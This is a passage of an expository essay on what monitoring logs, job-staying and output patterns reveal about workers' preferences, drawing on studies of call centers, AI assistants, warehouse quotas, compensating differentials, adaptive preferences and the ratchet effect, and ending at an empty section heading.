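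The link with treatment suggests that cheating depended on more than a fixed taste for money. Two employees with the same opportunity and pay could behave differently because one of them felt mistreated. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to good and bad treatment, and someone who invents pledges may come to think badly of the company to justify it. The experiment also doesn't show whether employees liked the work, since someone who stayed honest throughout may still have hated the calls.

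Another experiment with fundraising callers varied pay instead of detection. In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List examined more than 6,500 calls by over 80 workers. Paying workers by their rank among coworkers raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of coworkers. Adding a bonus reduced the misbehavior. An observer who saw these workers under only one pay scheme might call them dishonest if they were paid by rank, or unambitious if they were paid a fixed wage.

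Interviews also suggest that agents' behavior toward monitoring depends on who is using it. For *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 telecoms call-center workers in Britain and Greece. The workers had serious concerns about new technology but tended to "see through" it to the company's culture, its business model and their relationships with managers. If these workers are typical, a log from the same scoring program could mean different things in two centers.

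### An assistant trained on the best agents

The software company in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study scored conversations and also used them to train an AI assistant. During customer chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore. It ran on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Most agents who got the assistant did so between the fall of 2020 and the winter of 2021.

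The researchers had records of about 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 received the assistant. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small businesses in the United States. Because agents on the same team got access at different times, the researchers could compare each agent's change in performance with that of colleagues who didn't yet have it.

Access to the AI tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 percent, from 1.97 to about 2.3. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter on average, and customer satisfaction hardly changed. The 15 percent gain is at the low end of the 15 to 30 percent range that *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) gives for field experiments with generative AI.

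The gains went mainly to weaker and newer agents. The least skilled fifth solved 36 percent more problems per hour, and agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled fifth showed no significant gain in problems solved, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. This pattern makes sense if the assistant passed on the best agents' methods, which those agents already knew.

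The assistant also seems to have made the work more pleasant in some respects. Customers' messages became friendlier, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6 percent of chats. Among agents with less than six months' experience, attrition was about 10 percentage points lower than the usual 25 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are more cautious about the attrition result, because the company may have given the assistant to people it expected to stay.

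### Whose goals the assistant learned

The assistant learned from agents' conversations, but the company's goals determined which behavior counted as good. The developer labeled past conversations with outcomes such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. A further round of training favored replies that expressed empathy, pointed to the right technical documents and avoided unprofessional language. None of these labels recorded whether agents found it tolerable to work this way.

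Suppose agents can deal with an abusive customer in two ways. They can apologize and keep going, which solves the problem in 35 minutes, or warn the customer and end the chat. Most agents might prefer to end it. But if the labels reward solved problems, the assistant will learn from agents who apologized because their bonus depended on it, and will suggest an apology. The company may be entitled to want that, but it would be wrong to describe its suggestion as what agents prefer.

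The same applies to software meant to work without them. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes how to build an AI salesperson from recorded calls to replicate "effective human interactions". Effectiveness in a sales call is unlikely to include the salesperson's comfort.

Agents' one real choice was whether to use each suggestion. On average they followed 38 percent of suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat this choice as revealed preference and find that agents kept following the advice. The third of agents who followed it least at first, less than 20 percent of the time, were following it over 50 percent more often by the fifth month. The researchers consider this consistent with skeptical agents coming to value the assistant. Software outages offer some support, because agents who had used the assistant for several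 months still finished chats faster during an outage than before they had it, especially if they had followed its advice closely. They had apparently learned something useful.

The best agents increased their use of suggestions as quickly as anyone, even though they gained little and the quality of their work slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some relied on the assistant too much because accepting an adequate reply took less effort than writing a better one. An agent whose bonus depends on chats per hour may also accept a suggestion she finds stilted because it saves her a minute. Her choice shows that the suggestion was worth using under that bonus, but she might write her own reply under a different one.

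Managers told the researchers that agents had probably earned larger bonuses with the assistant, but that companies commonly adjust targets when too many people meet them. An agent who expects this has a reason to hold back her best methods. If she did, the conversations used for training would omit some of what she knows.

### Monitoring, output and strain

Two large reviews have combined the research on whether electronic monitoring improves work and how it affects the people monitored. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, pooled 70 samples of workers and experimental volunteers. They expressed the results as correlations, where 0 means no association and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

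| Outcome | All studies | Studies in workplaces | Monitoring that gives workers feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Performance | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Counterproductive behavior, such as loafing | 0.09 | Too few studies to compare | Too few studies to compare |

The average correlations are small. If half of a workforce were monitored, a correlation of 0.16 would mean that roughly 58 percent of the monitored workers and 42 percent of the unmonitored workers were in the more stressed half. None of the performance figures is clearly different from zero. Laboratory studies found no effect on stress, perhaps because a bad score has few consequences for a student who puts pegs in a box for five minutes.

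The last column is the most relevant to call centers, where agents often see their scores, though the analysis was exploratory. Performance targets showed a similar pattern. The correlation between monitoring and satisfaction was −0.25 where monitoring came with targets and −0.08 where it didn't. Workers may find monitoring easier to ignore when nothing depends on it.

Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, reached a similar conclusion from 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. They did find higher stress among monitored workers, whatever form the monitoring took, although workers had better attitudes toward monitoring that was open and less invasive. The two reviews probably share many studies, so their findings are only partly independent.

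Monitoring can help in some workplaces even if its average effect is near zero. Bhave found in *The Invisible Eye?* that call quality was better when call center agents were electronically assessed more often, and the fundraising experiment shows that checking can prevent fraud. The positive correlation between monitoring and loafing doesn't contradict this, because many of the studies are one-time surveys, and employers may install monitoring where people already loaf. But some of the apparent performance gains may be gaming, since researchers often measure performance with the same scores that agents are trying to raise.

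Most of this research predates AI scoring, and half of the studies in Siegel and colleagues' review date from 2009 or earlier. The newer evidence is mixed. Deng, Lu and colleagues found in *The power of precision* that algorithmic monitoring and evaluation can make employees feel that their organization is fairer, which improves their well-being. This is plausible where the alternative is a supervisor who listens to five calls a month and favors some agents. But it depends on the software scoring the same call in the same way, and *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) found that language models often don't. Their judgments of a call changed when the researchers added notes about the agent's past coaching. An agent with a bad record could therefore get a worse score for the same conversation, and her next coaching note would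 reflect that score.

AI can also add work that the usual measures miss. Service representatives in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025) found that an assistant was good at picking out relevant details when customers rambled, but they had to check its output for errors and rewrite it to meet formal rules. The study does not establish whether the assistant raised or lowered their psychological burden overall, and a count of finished calls would not settle this either.

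Performance data don't capture a rise in strain when output stays level. Suppose 100 agents take 50 calls a day each, and the employer begins to score every call. The number who go home exhausted rises from 20 to 30, but the agents still take 5,000 calls a day, so the output data show no change. Managers may not learn about the strain from the agents either. In an account from the DeGroote School of Business, a researcher argues that workers who have no union protection and fear management don't report what is wrong with a new technology.

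Under the formula for the picker's choice, even a more detailed log may not reveal that an agent dislikes being scored. Suppose she can handle a call carefully, which is worth 1 to her, or hurriedly, which is worth 0. The formula implies that she is careful 73 percent of the time. Suppose also that she dislikes the scoring enough to lower the value of every call by 2, however she handles it. Careful calls are then worth −1 and hurried ones −2. The gap is still 1, so she is still careful 73 percent of the time, and her log matches that of a colleague who doesn't mind the scoring. If the scoring also rewards careful calls, she will handle more calls carefully, and the log will show only an improvement.

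A call-center worker's dislike of being scored can affect her behavior only if one of her options is free of scoring. Researchers can create such an option, much as the economists Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais offered call-center applicants a choice of working arrangements. Otherwise, her main way to avoid scoring is to quit.

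## Whether staying in a job shows that a worker wants it

Staying in a job is a choice, so it gives some evidence of what a worker wants, but how much depends on what the worker would lose by leaving and what they know about other jobs. A call-center agent can usually quit if she hates having software score her calls, so her staying may suggest that she doesn't mind the scoring much or that her pay makes up for it. An employer could make the same argument about a warehouse quota, since pickers who dislike the terms are free to leave.

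### What staying proves

Suppose a warehouse picker's job is worth $10,000 to her over the next year, counting the pay, the strain, her friends there and everything else she cares about. A job at another warehouse would be worth $10,800, but moving would cost her $1,200, mostly in pay lost between the two jobs. Moving would leave her with $9,600, so she stays, even though she likes the other job better.

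She stays whenever

V ≥ A − C

where V is the value of her present job, A is the value of the best alternative she knows of, and C is the cost of moving. An observer who knew A and C but not V could conclude only that V was at least $9,600. She might prefer the other job by as much as $1,200.

The picker would bear the cost of moving only once, while the better job would be worth an extra $800 to her every year. She should move if she expects to keep the new job for two years, since the extra value would total $1,600, but she should stay if she expects to last only a year in any warehouse. Insecure work can therefore discourage people from looking for better work.

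Leaving is also risky. Suppose moving costs nothing, but the picker has to quit before she can look for work because her shifts clash with interviews. She has a 90 percent chance of getting the $10,800 job and a 10 percent chance of months without work, which would make the year worth only $2,000. On average, quitting is worth $9,920, so again she stays. If she had no savings, a smaller risk might stop her. She also can't be sure that the new job is worth $10,800. Mas (2025), in *Non-Wage Amenities*, a review of research on working conditions, points out that workers often learn a job's true value only after some time in it.

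Many workers don't know what they could earn elsewhere. Jäger, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, asked German employees how their pay would change if they had to leave their employer. They compared the answers with official records of how pay changed for coworkers who had left and spent some time unemployed. Workers whose pay would have changed by 10 percent expected a change of only 1 percent. They seemed to assume that other firms paid about what their own firm did.

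Underestimating outside pay matters most in badly paid jobs. If a picker earns $10,000 and could earn $11,000 elsewhere, she will expect about $10,100, and any moving cost above $100 will keep her where she is. Jäger and colleagues found that workers at firms around the 25th percentile of pay underestimated what they could earn elsewhere by around 10 percentage points. In an online experiment, they told randomly chosen people what similar workers earned. Raising a person's estimate of outside pay by 10 percentage points raised the stated probability of quitting by 2.6 percentage points, which would mean about 11 percent more quits from these low-paying firms. People stated these intentions at the end of a survey, and fewer may actually have quit. Still, some workers who look loyal to a low-paying employer apparently stay because they don't know they could earn more elsewhere.

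### Why unpleasant jobs don't reliably pay more

Economists extend the argument that unhappy workers can leave, using differences in pay to infer how much workers dislike a feature of a job. Suppose two warehouses are identical except that one logs idle time. If pickers could switch freely, the warehouse with the log would lose staff until it paid enough extra to keep them. The extra pay is called a compensating wage differential, an idea that goes back at least to Adam Smith in 1776. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a job as a tied sale, in which a worker sells her labor and buys the job's features. On this view, if payroll data show a gap of $1 an hour between the warehouses, that is how much extra pay workers require to accept the log.

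Even when the theory holds, the pay gap measures only how much the log bothers the worker whom the extra dollar just persuades to stay. Her colleagues may mind it much less. Mas gives the example of workplace safety, where most firms make their workplaces safer when injuries become more expensive for them. The remaining dangerous jobs go to the people who mind danger least, so the extra pay for danger shrinks even though nobody minds danger less than before.

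Some studies find the predicted gaps. Mas cites work by Stern on new biology PhDs who had several job offers at once. Among the offers made to the same person, jobs with more freedom to do research paid less. Comparing different people hid this, because the candidates who attracted research jobs were also offered higher pay in general. Another study that Mas cites, by Wissmann, found that the daily earnings of marginal workers in German bars and restaurants fell by 2.5 percent after a smoking ban made the air cleaner.

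More often these pay gaps are missing. In *The pervasive absence of compensating differentials*, Bonhomme and Jolivet (2009) followed workers in eight European countries and estimated how much they cared about five features of their jobs, such as job security and type of work. The workers had strong preferences, especially for security, but jobs without these features didn't pay significantly more. In the researchers' simulations, the gaps appeared only when search frictions, the time and luck it takes to find a better opening, were extremely low.

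Frictions can make workers appear to want a working condition they dislike. Suppose one warehouse pays $20 an hour and keeps an idle-time log, and another pays $23 and doesn't. Every picker dislikes the log as much as a pay cut of $2 an hour, so the two jobs are worth $18 and $23 an hour to them. Everyone at the first warehouse would rather work at the second, but it has no vacancies. An observer who assumes the pay gap reflects how pickers value the log will see that the job with the log pays $3 less and conclude that they would give up $3 an hour to have one. That assumption would be correct only if the jobs were equally good overall, in which case the job with the log would pay $2 more. It pays $3 less because it is worth $5 an hour less overall.

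Real labor markets seem to contain many such pairs of jobs. According to Mas, every study he knows of finds that higher-paying firms also tend to have better conditions. When workers can't change jobs instantly, a firm that offers a better deal attracts and keeps more staff, so some firms offer good deals while others stay in business with bad ones. A firm that wants to make its jobs more attractive will usually improve both pay and conditions.

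According to Mas, the average worker would give up about 8 percent of pay to work from home, yet jobs that allow it pay about 10 percent more than similar jobs that don't. Workers' skills can't explain this 18-point gap, since within a firm the less productive workers tend to choose to work from home, which should lower their average pay. Mas therefore looks at differences between firms. More productive firms share some of their gains with staff and also hire more skilled people, and on his figures, pay rises by 0.96 percent for each 1 percent of extra productivity. Firms that allow home working would have to be at least 21 percent more productive than the others to hide the pay cut workers would accept. An observer with only the pay data would have concluded that people dislike working from home.

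Economists hoped to avoid such errors by following the same people from job to job, which removes differences in skill. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, recounts how this exposed other biases, including some from frictions and workers' decisions about when to move. For instance, the picker in the $20 job would accept a job without a log if it paid more than $18 and decline it otherwise. The data would include the offer she accepted but not the ones she declined, so her move would come with either a raise or a pay cut smaller than the $2 she was willing to take.

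If workers could choose freely, those who most disliked a condition would be the least likely to work under it. Workers do sort this way to some extent. Mas cites evidence that sociable people tend to work in jobs with more human contact and that single parents are especially averse to risky occupations. But workers who would give up a lot of pay to avoid irregular schedules set by their employer are just as likely as others to work them, so working unpredictable shifts for years isn't a sign that someone tolerates them.

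Frictions also give employers power over pay, which economists call monopsony power. If a firm can cut wages by 5 percent and lose only a few workers, it can pay workers less than their work is worth. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) draws on Sokolova and Sorensen's review of many studies, which corrected for researchers' selective reporting of results. The review implies that firms could pay about 12 percent less than the value of what an additional worker produces. Employers seem to have more of this power over women, nurses and teachers.

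Workers who tolerate low pay aren't necessarily trapped. Mas observes that a firm can pay less because its workers have friends there or live nearby, and that many of these workers are still better off than they would be elsewhere. Payroll records can look the same whether a warehouse picker stays for her friends or because no bus goes to the other warehouse.

### What quits and moves reveal in bulk

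One worker's decision to stay proves little, but the moves of millions of workers can show which firms workers prefer. *Ranking Firms Using Revealed Preference* (Sorkin, 2018) uses American records covering about half a million firms. Suppose firms A and B are the same size and make the same number of offers to each other's workers. If more workers accept A's offers than B's, workers in general must prefer A. If B also pays more, A must have better conditions, even if nobody has measured them.

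Sorkin ranked half a million firms this way by adapting PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. A page ranks highly if highly ranked pages link to it. Similarly, a firm ranks highly if it hires from highly ranked firms and few of its workers leave. Sorkin adjusted for each firm's size and the number of offers it made. If unusually many people left a shrinking firm at once, the method treated them as probably laid off rather than choosing to leave.

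About 40 percent of moves between employers were to lower-paying firms. Sorkin attributes only 40 percent of those, or about one in six of all moves, to better conditions, and the rest to layoffs and personal circumstances. Even so, the estimates suggest that compensating differentials account for over half of the variation in earnings that comes from differences between firms. Because the method uses workers' moves to measure how good each firm is overall, it can detect compensation that ordinary pay comparisons miss. The results by industry also look sensible, since education appears to have good conditions for its pay, and mining and manufacturing bad ones.

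Sorkin had no data on hours, so some of what looks like better conditions may be shorter working weeks. The model also leaves out moving costs and lasting differences in taste. Sorkin replies that such omissions matter only if they systematically push people towards lower-paying firms, since the model already allows for personal reasons behind any single move. That is a reasonable defense of a ranking of firms, but a picker could still strongly prefer a firm near the bottom.

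Quit rates can also be used to estimate how much a feature of a job is worth to workers in wages. Mas describes an approach by Gronberg and Reed that uses how long people stay in their jobs. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 pickers at a warehouse quit each month, and that a raise of $1 an hour would reduce this to 30, while switching off the idle-time log would reduce it to 35. Switching off the log has half the effect of the raise, so the log is about as bad for workers as losing 50 cents an hour. Moving costs keep many unhappy pickers from quitting, but they do so whether the warehouse raises pay or switches off the log, so the comparison can still work.

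The price comes from pickers who were close to leaving, and they may have better outside options than the rest. A picker who could never afford to quit doesn't affect the price, however much she hates the log. And as with call scoring, a dislike of the log can't be inferred from job moves if every employer within reach keeps one.

### Accepting less from an AI manager

A worker may also keep working without complaint after her pay falls. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with 382 Minecraft players in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025). Each worker had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe, a task that takes several steps and allows different strategies. After each round, a manager rated the worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents.

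The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of four kinds of manager. The first was another human player, and the second was a human who saw an AI program's recommendation. The third was that program itself, which judged progress by rules that people had defined. The fourth was a different program, which the researchers had trained on people's ratings of videos of the game.

| Manager | Average bonus per round | Fairness, compared with a human manager | Motivation, compared with a human manager |
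|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | | |
| Human with AI recommendations | 26 cents | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| AI using rules | 18 cents | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| AI trained on video ratings | 11 cents | Lower | Lower |

Before they started, workers had rated their own skill on the same scale. Their ratings would have earned them an average of about 28 cents a round, close to what human managers paid. Workers whom human managers rated lower than they had rated themselves tended to find the rating unfair. This reaction was weaker under the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people see less disrespect in a low rating from a machine, and they warn of "silent exploitation" if employers take advantage of this.

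Over three rounds, workers under the rule-based AI earned 33 cents less than those under human managers. This was only about 4 percent of total pay, because everyone also received $7.80 for completing the study. Workers could not switch managers or compare experiences with one another, and the completion fee gave them a reason to finish regardless of what they thought of the ratings.

The finding on motivation is also less certain than the title suggests. The researchers measured motivation by asking workers about enjoyment, effort, pressure and freedom of choice. The estimated change under the rule-based AI was slightly negative, and its margin of error includes a drop as large as the one they detected under the harsher program, so the study may have been too small to detect a real decline.

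The stronger result is that the same disappointment felt less unfair to workers when it came from a machine. An employer that relied on complaints to learn when pay was too low would receive fewer of them after switching to a machine manager, even if workers would still have preferred the higher bonus. The researchers could have found out which manager workers preferred by letting them try both, showing them what each paid, and offering them a choice for the final round.

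### When wants adjust to the options

If pickers who have worked at a warehouse for years seem happier with the pace than new ones, the simplest explanation is that the unhappy ones left. Suppose a warehouse hires 100 pickers, half of whom dislike the pace. Within a year, 30 of those 50 quit, along with 10 of the other 50. The share who dislike the pace falls from 50 to 33 percent without anyone changing their mind.

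People's preferences also change. The philosopher Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be a measure of justice if those wants depend on what people can get. A picker who stops wanting a slower job because she has given up on getting one has formed what Elster called an adaptive preference. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and from learning by experience. A picker may instead lose interest in slower work because she has found that time passes more quickly when she works fast.

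Elster distinguishes learning from sour grapes partly by whether the change in preference would reverse. If the picker has learned something about fast work, she should still prefer it after a slower job becomes available, whereas the new option might revive her old wish if she had merely given up on slower work. An observer therefore has to see what she does once she has the option, and perhaps give her time to get used to having it.

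Amartya Sen worried that measures of satisfaction would make the most deprived people look well off. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which almost half of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5 percent of widows did. Sen did not believe the widows were healthier. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum described Jayamma, who spent decades carrying bricks on her head at a kiln in Kerala. Women there earned less than men and had no chance of promotion, but Jayamma did not protest, because she took this to be how things were. Nussbaum concluded that governments should judge people's lives by what they are able to do and be, such as staying healthy, and not only by how satisfied they say they are.

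Her silence could have had several causes, though. She may have stopped wanting equal pay, wanted it but thought protest was hopeless, or not known that women elsewhere had it. Better information would help only if she didn't know, as it did for some of the German workers who underestimated their outside options. If she thought protest was hopeless, she would still want equal pay, and a researcher could find that out by asking her.

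### Games that make hard work absorbing

The sociologist Michael Burawoy described another way work can shape what people want. In the 1970s he took a job as a factory machine operator, and he published his account as *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). The operators received a bonus for exceeding their quota and treated earning it as a game, which they called "making out". Burawoy became absorbed in winning, even though he believed his effort served the company at his expense. He thought neither coercion nor the extra money explained how hard he worked. The game distracted the operators from asking whether its rules were fair, and he concluded that "consent rather than fear ruled the shop floor".

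Burawoy's output showed that he wanted to win once he was at the machine. It would have looked like evidence of a taste for hard work, but it did not show that he would have chosen the game over an easier job. The operators' pleasure in the game may still have been real, and an observer who dismissed it as a trick would miss something they valued.

In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) looked for similar games at Amazon. Cheon spent two years studying three online communities of warehouse workers and interviewed 16 people from warehouses in 12 American states. In one of the "tricks" workers described, a stower with ten copies of a book scans the same copy ten times and then shelves the whole pile at once, which lowers her average time per item.

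Cheon and Erickson sort the tricks by how far workers go along with the rules:

- Most tricks help workers reach a high rate or avoid idle time on their record. Workers outwit the software but accept the target.
- Some break minor rules unnoticed, such as sitting on a case of water where there are no chairs.
- Others avoid the work altogether, such as clocking in from elsewhere with a false GPS location.

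Cheon and Erickson argue that the first two kinds combine resistance with consent. This follows partly from the definition they take from Burawoy, in which playing a game produces consent to its rules. Their interviews suggest more varied motives. One worker described a trick with evident pride, but another used tricks because she was "concerned about my rate". Burawoy's operators were playing for a bonus, whereas Amazon's pickers mostly play to avoid discipline. A picker could therefore become very good at the game and still stop playing if nobody penalized her for losing.

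The interviewees were mostly in their twenties and active in online forums, and many other workers declined to talk, so the study can't show how common each motive is. But it does show that a worker who finds clever ways to meet a target doesn't necessarily endorse it.

### The case for believing workers who say they are content

All these accounts of shaped preferences are open to the objection that they condescend to workers. If a picker says she likes her job, it is condescending to conclude from a philosophical argument or a computer program's output that she only thinks so. She knows the work, her family's needs and the other jobs in town much better than an outside observer does. A theory of adaptation can also become impossible to refute. If an observer believes workers who complain and attributes other workers' lack of complaint to adaptation, no answer could count in the job's favor.

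In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader proposed a test for suspect preferences that most preferences would pass. A preference fails only if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and the person would probably give it up after reflecting on it under better conditions. Khader also warned that outsiders often mistake a sensible compromise for a distorted preference. Someone who accepts one harm to avoid a worse one may still want to avoid both.

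Suppose one picker enjoys fast shifts. Another drinks almost nothing at work so that she needs fewer restroom trips, and she says she doesn't mind. The first picker's preference passes the test unless the pace is harming her. The second picker's habit endangers her health, and she acquired it under a rule that penalized idle time. To investigate whether she would give it up, an observer can talk to her and excuse restroom trips from the log for a few months. For Khader, a suspect preference is a reason to talk with the person but doesn't entitle anyone to overrule her.

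The test still needs an account of basic flourishing, which people will disagree about. It is also little help in milder cases, such as a picker who has stopped hoping for interesting work. But it places the burden of proof on whoever wants to disregard what a worker says. That protects workers from employers too, since a company could just as easily claim that pickers who complain about a quota would be unhappier without it.

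### Voluntary choices from poor options

Some philosophers have asked whether a worker with only bad options chooses voluntarily. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that even a person who must work or starve chooses voluntarily if nature, or other people acting within their rights, removed the other options. G. A. Cohen objected that this account implies that a rightly convicted prisoner isn't forced to stay in prison.

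In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer distinguishes threats from offers. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave a person worse off than some baseline, which often depends on what she has a right to expect. "Pick 400 items an hour or lose your job" is therefore a threat if the worker is entitled to keep her job at a slower pace. If she isn't, it may just be the terms of an offer. In *Exploitation* (1996), he argues that an employer can take unfair advantage of a worker even if she agrees to the deal voluntarily and benefits from it.

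These questions matter for whether a contract should bind a worker and whether anyone has wronged her, but they don't affect what her choice shows about her preferences. Suppose two warehouse pickers live in different towns, each with only one warehouse left to work at. A flood destroyed the other warehouse in the first picker's town, and the second picker's employer had the competing warehouse burned down. On Nozick's account, the first picker stays voluntarily and the second may not. Yet they face the same options, so their decisions to stay provide the same evidence about how they feel about the work.

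A forced choice can reveal a lot about what someone prefers. Someone who hands her wallet to an armed robber isn't acting voluntarily, but she clearly values her life more than the wallet. Conversely, a picker whose only alternative is unemployment may give valid consent to a quota, but an observer may still not know whether she would keep the quota if she could have the same job without it.

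## What workers hide when the employer learns from their behavior

Workers who know that their employer is learning from their behavior can change what it learns. A warehouse picker who stays in her job still decides how much of her ability to show. If the company will use this month's scans to set next month's quota, working at full speed may hurt her more than it helps. A driver whose accepted trips help determine her next offer has a similar problem, and so does an office worker whose recorded screen may train software to do her job.

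### The ratchet effect

Economists call it the ratchet effect when workers hold back because good performance today raises tomorrow's target. Suppose beating the quota would earn the picker a bonus worth 10 to her this month, after allowing for the effort. The company would then raise her quota, leaving her 15 worse off next month. She values anything a month away at 90 percent of its worth now (a discount factor of 0.9), so that loss counts as 13.5. Beating the quota would leave her 3.5 worse off overall, so she hides her speed by exactly meeting the quota.

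Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that she will leave before the new quota takes effect. The expected cost falls to 6.75, so she gains 3.25 by beating the quota and shows her speed. She would do so whenever her chance of leaving was above about 26 percent. An observer comparing temporary and permanent pickers might therefore conclude that temporary workers enjoy speed more, when they simply won't be around for the higher target. (Temporary workers who hope for a permanent job may have other reasons to hurry.)

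The company can also remove the worker's reason to hide her speed by making a binding promise not to raise the quota. She then keeps the full 10. But she has to believe the promise, and the company will be tempted to break it once she has shown how fast she can work.

The threat of dismissal and the ratchet effect distort a log in opposite directions. A quota of 400 items an hour makes a picker who would like to do 350 work faster, while the prospect of a higher quota makes one who could comfortably do 450 work slower. Both may average just over 400, and an observer who assumes that pace reflects preference will conclude that they prefer the same pace. Bunching just above the target is a sign of distortion, but the log doesn't show who is hurrying and who is holding back. Suspending discipline would slow the first picker down, and a believable promise to freeze the quota would speed the second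 up.

### From a machine shop to the laboratory

The sociologist Donald Roy saw workers hold back this way in the 1940s. He spent most of a year operating a drill in a machine shop, kept a diary of his output, and published the results as *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). Michael Burawoy, who described factory work as a game, later worked in the same plant.

The shop paid operators by the piece but guaranteed them at least 85 cents an hour. On well-priced jobs, operators stopped at about $1.25 an hour even when they could have earned more. A workmate told Roy that turning in $1.50 would bring the company's time-study staff down the next day to cut the price. On badly priced jobs, where hard work would barely beat the guarantee, operators slowed down and took the 85 cents. Roy's output therefore fell into two clusters, one near the $1.25 ceiling and one well below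 the guarantee.

The same operators produced both clusters, depending on the price of the job and what they expected the company to do next. Someone with only the production records could mistake the ceiling for a daily income target of $10, like the targets some economists attribute to cab drivers, and the slow hours for laziness. Roy's evidence comes from one shop during a wartime labor shortage, when operators had less reason to fear dismissal than Amazon's pickers do.

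Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole set out the standard theory of the ratchet effect in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985). In their model, a central planner rewards a factory for output without knowing how productive it could be. The planner can't commit to next year's terms and will make them tougher for a factory that proves productive. Productive factories may all reveal that they are productive, all imitate unproductive ones, or some may reveal it while others imitate. To get them to reveal it, the planner has to offer a larger reward this year.

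How much an observer can learn from output depends on how many fast workers hide their speed. Suppose half of 100 pickers are fast. If all the fast ones hide it, everyone works at the quota, and the observer can't tell from a picker's record whether she is fast. If half of them hide it, 75 pickers work at the quota, 25 of whom are fast. An observer who assumed that everyone working at the quota was slow would be wrong about one in three of them.

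Gary Charness, Peter Kuhn and Marie Claire Villeval tested how competition affects workers' hiding of their ability in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011). Participants in their laboratory experiment played firms and workers, and firms could base later terms on what a worker's early choices revealed. Without competition, many able workers hid their ability. When the researchers introduced competition after the early choices, the hiding almost disappeared, whether the market favored workers or firms.

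When firms compete for workers, an able worker has less reason to hide her ability because she can take her proven ability to a rival. When workers compete for jobs, they probably stop hiding because firms can push pay down anyway, so hiding does little to protect it. Full effort can therefore come from workers with good outside options or from workers with hardly any bargaining power, and an observer can't tell which from effort alone.

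### When one worker's speed raises everyone's target

Many employers set targets from the results of a whole team, which can give each worker a reason to speed up even when all of them would be better off holding back. Suppose 100 pickers share a quota, and each one who beats it imposes a loss of 0.15 on every picker next month. A picker who speeds up gains 10 and adds only 0.135 to her own discounted loss, so she does better by speeding up whatever the others do. But if all 100 speed up, each loses 13.5 and ends up 3.5 worse off than if none had.

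Fast records from such a team don't show that the pickers prefer this race to all working more slowly for a month. Roy's operators faced the same problem, because a price cut would affect everyone who ran that job, and they warned newcomers about the ceiling. *It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2025) takes its title from a Reddit post that describes the race in warehouses, delivery and call centers. Workers slower than average face discipline, so people sacrifice quality and safety to work faster, and the expectations rise again.

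Sum and colleagues analyzed 200 Reddit posts about workplace surveillance from 2019 to 2022 and interviewed ten employees and managers. They found workers resisting through soldiering, obfuscation, commiseration and quitting, which affect an employer's data differently. Soldiering, or deliberately working below one's ability, lowers measured output, but the measurement is still accurate because the worker did finish fewer tasks. Obfuscation makes the measurement false. For example, earlier studies they cite describe call-center workers who left a line open after a call ended or pretended to be talking. Someone inferring preferences from the call log might conclude that these workers like long conversations.

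The employer's log doesn't record workers commiserating online, and unhappy workers who quit no longer appear in it. The study can't show how common any of these tactics is, because the researchers looked for posts about surveillance with many comments, and 70 of the 200 posts came from the forum r/antiwork.

### Refusing low offers together

Workers can make themselves look less able by hiding their speed, or more expensive by refusing low offers. In 2021, Bloomberg reported on #DeclineNow, an online group of about 40,000 couriers for the American delivery app DoorDash. Its organizers urged members to turn down any delivery that paid less than $7. A lone refusal achieves little because the app can offer the order to another courier. But if enough nearby couriers refuse, the platform has to raise its offer or leave the order undelivered.

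A driver's refusal of $9 shows that she wants more than $9 only if she gains nothing else by refusing, and a campaign like this one gives her something to gain. Suppose a courier's minimum is $5 when refusing brings no later gain. She fears no penalty, and she now expects a refusal to bring her $2 in better offers later. She declines $6, because it is only $1 above her minimum, and accepts nothing below $7. A platform that ignores the later gain will overestimate her minimum by $2.

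Drivers can also create the appearance of a shortage. In 2019, the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together shortly before flights landed. When fares rose, the drivers logged back in. Data from those minutes would suggest that hardly any drivers at the airport wanted to work, although they were waiting in their cars to start. Both reports concern particular groups, so they don't show how many drivers refuse work for strategic reasons.

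### What workers do when they learn that their records train AI

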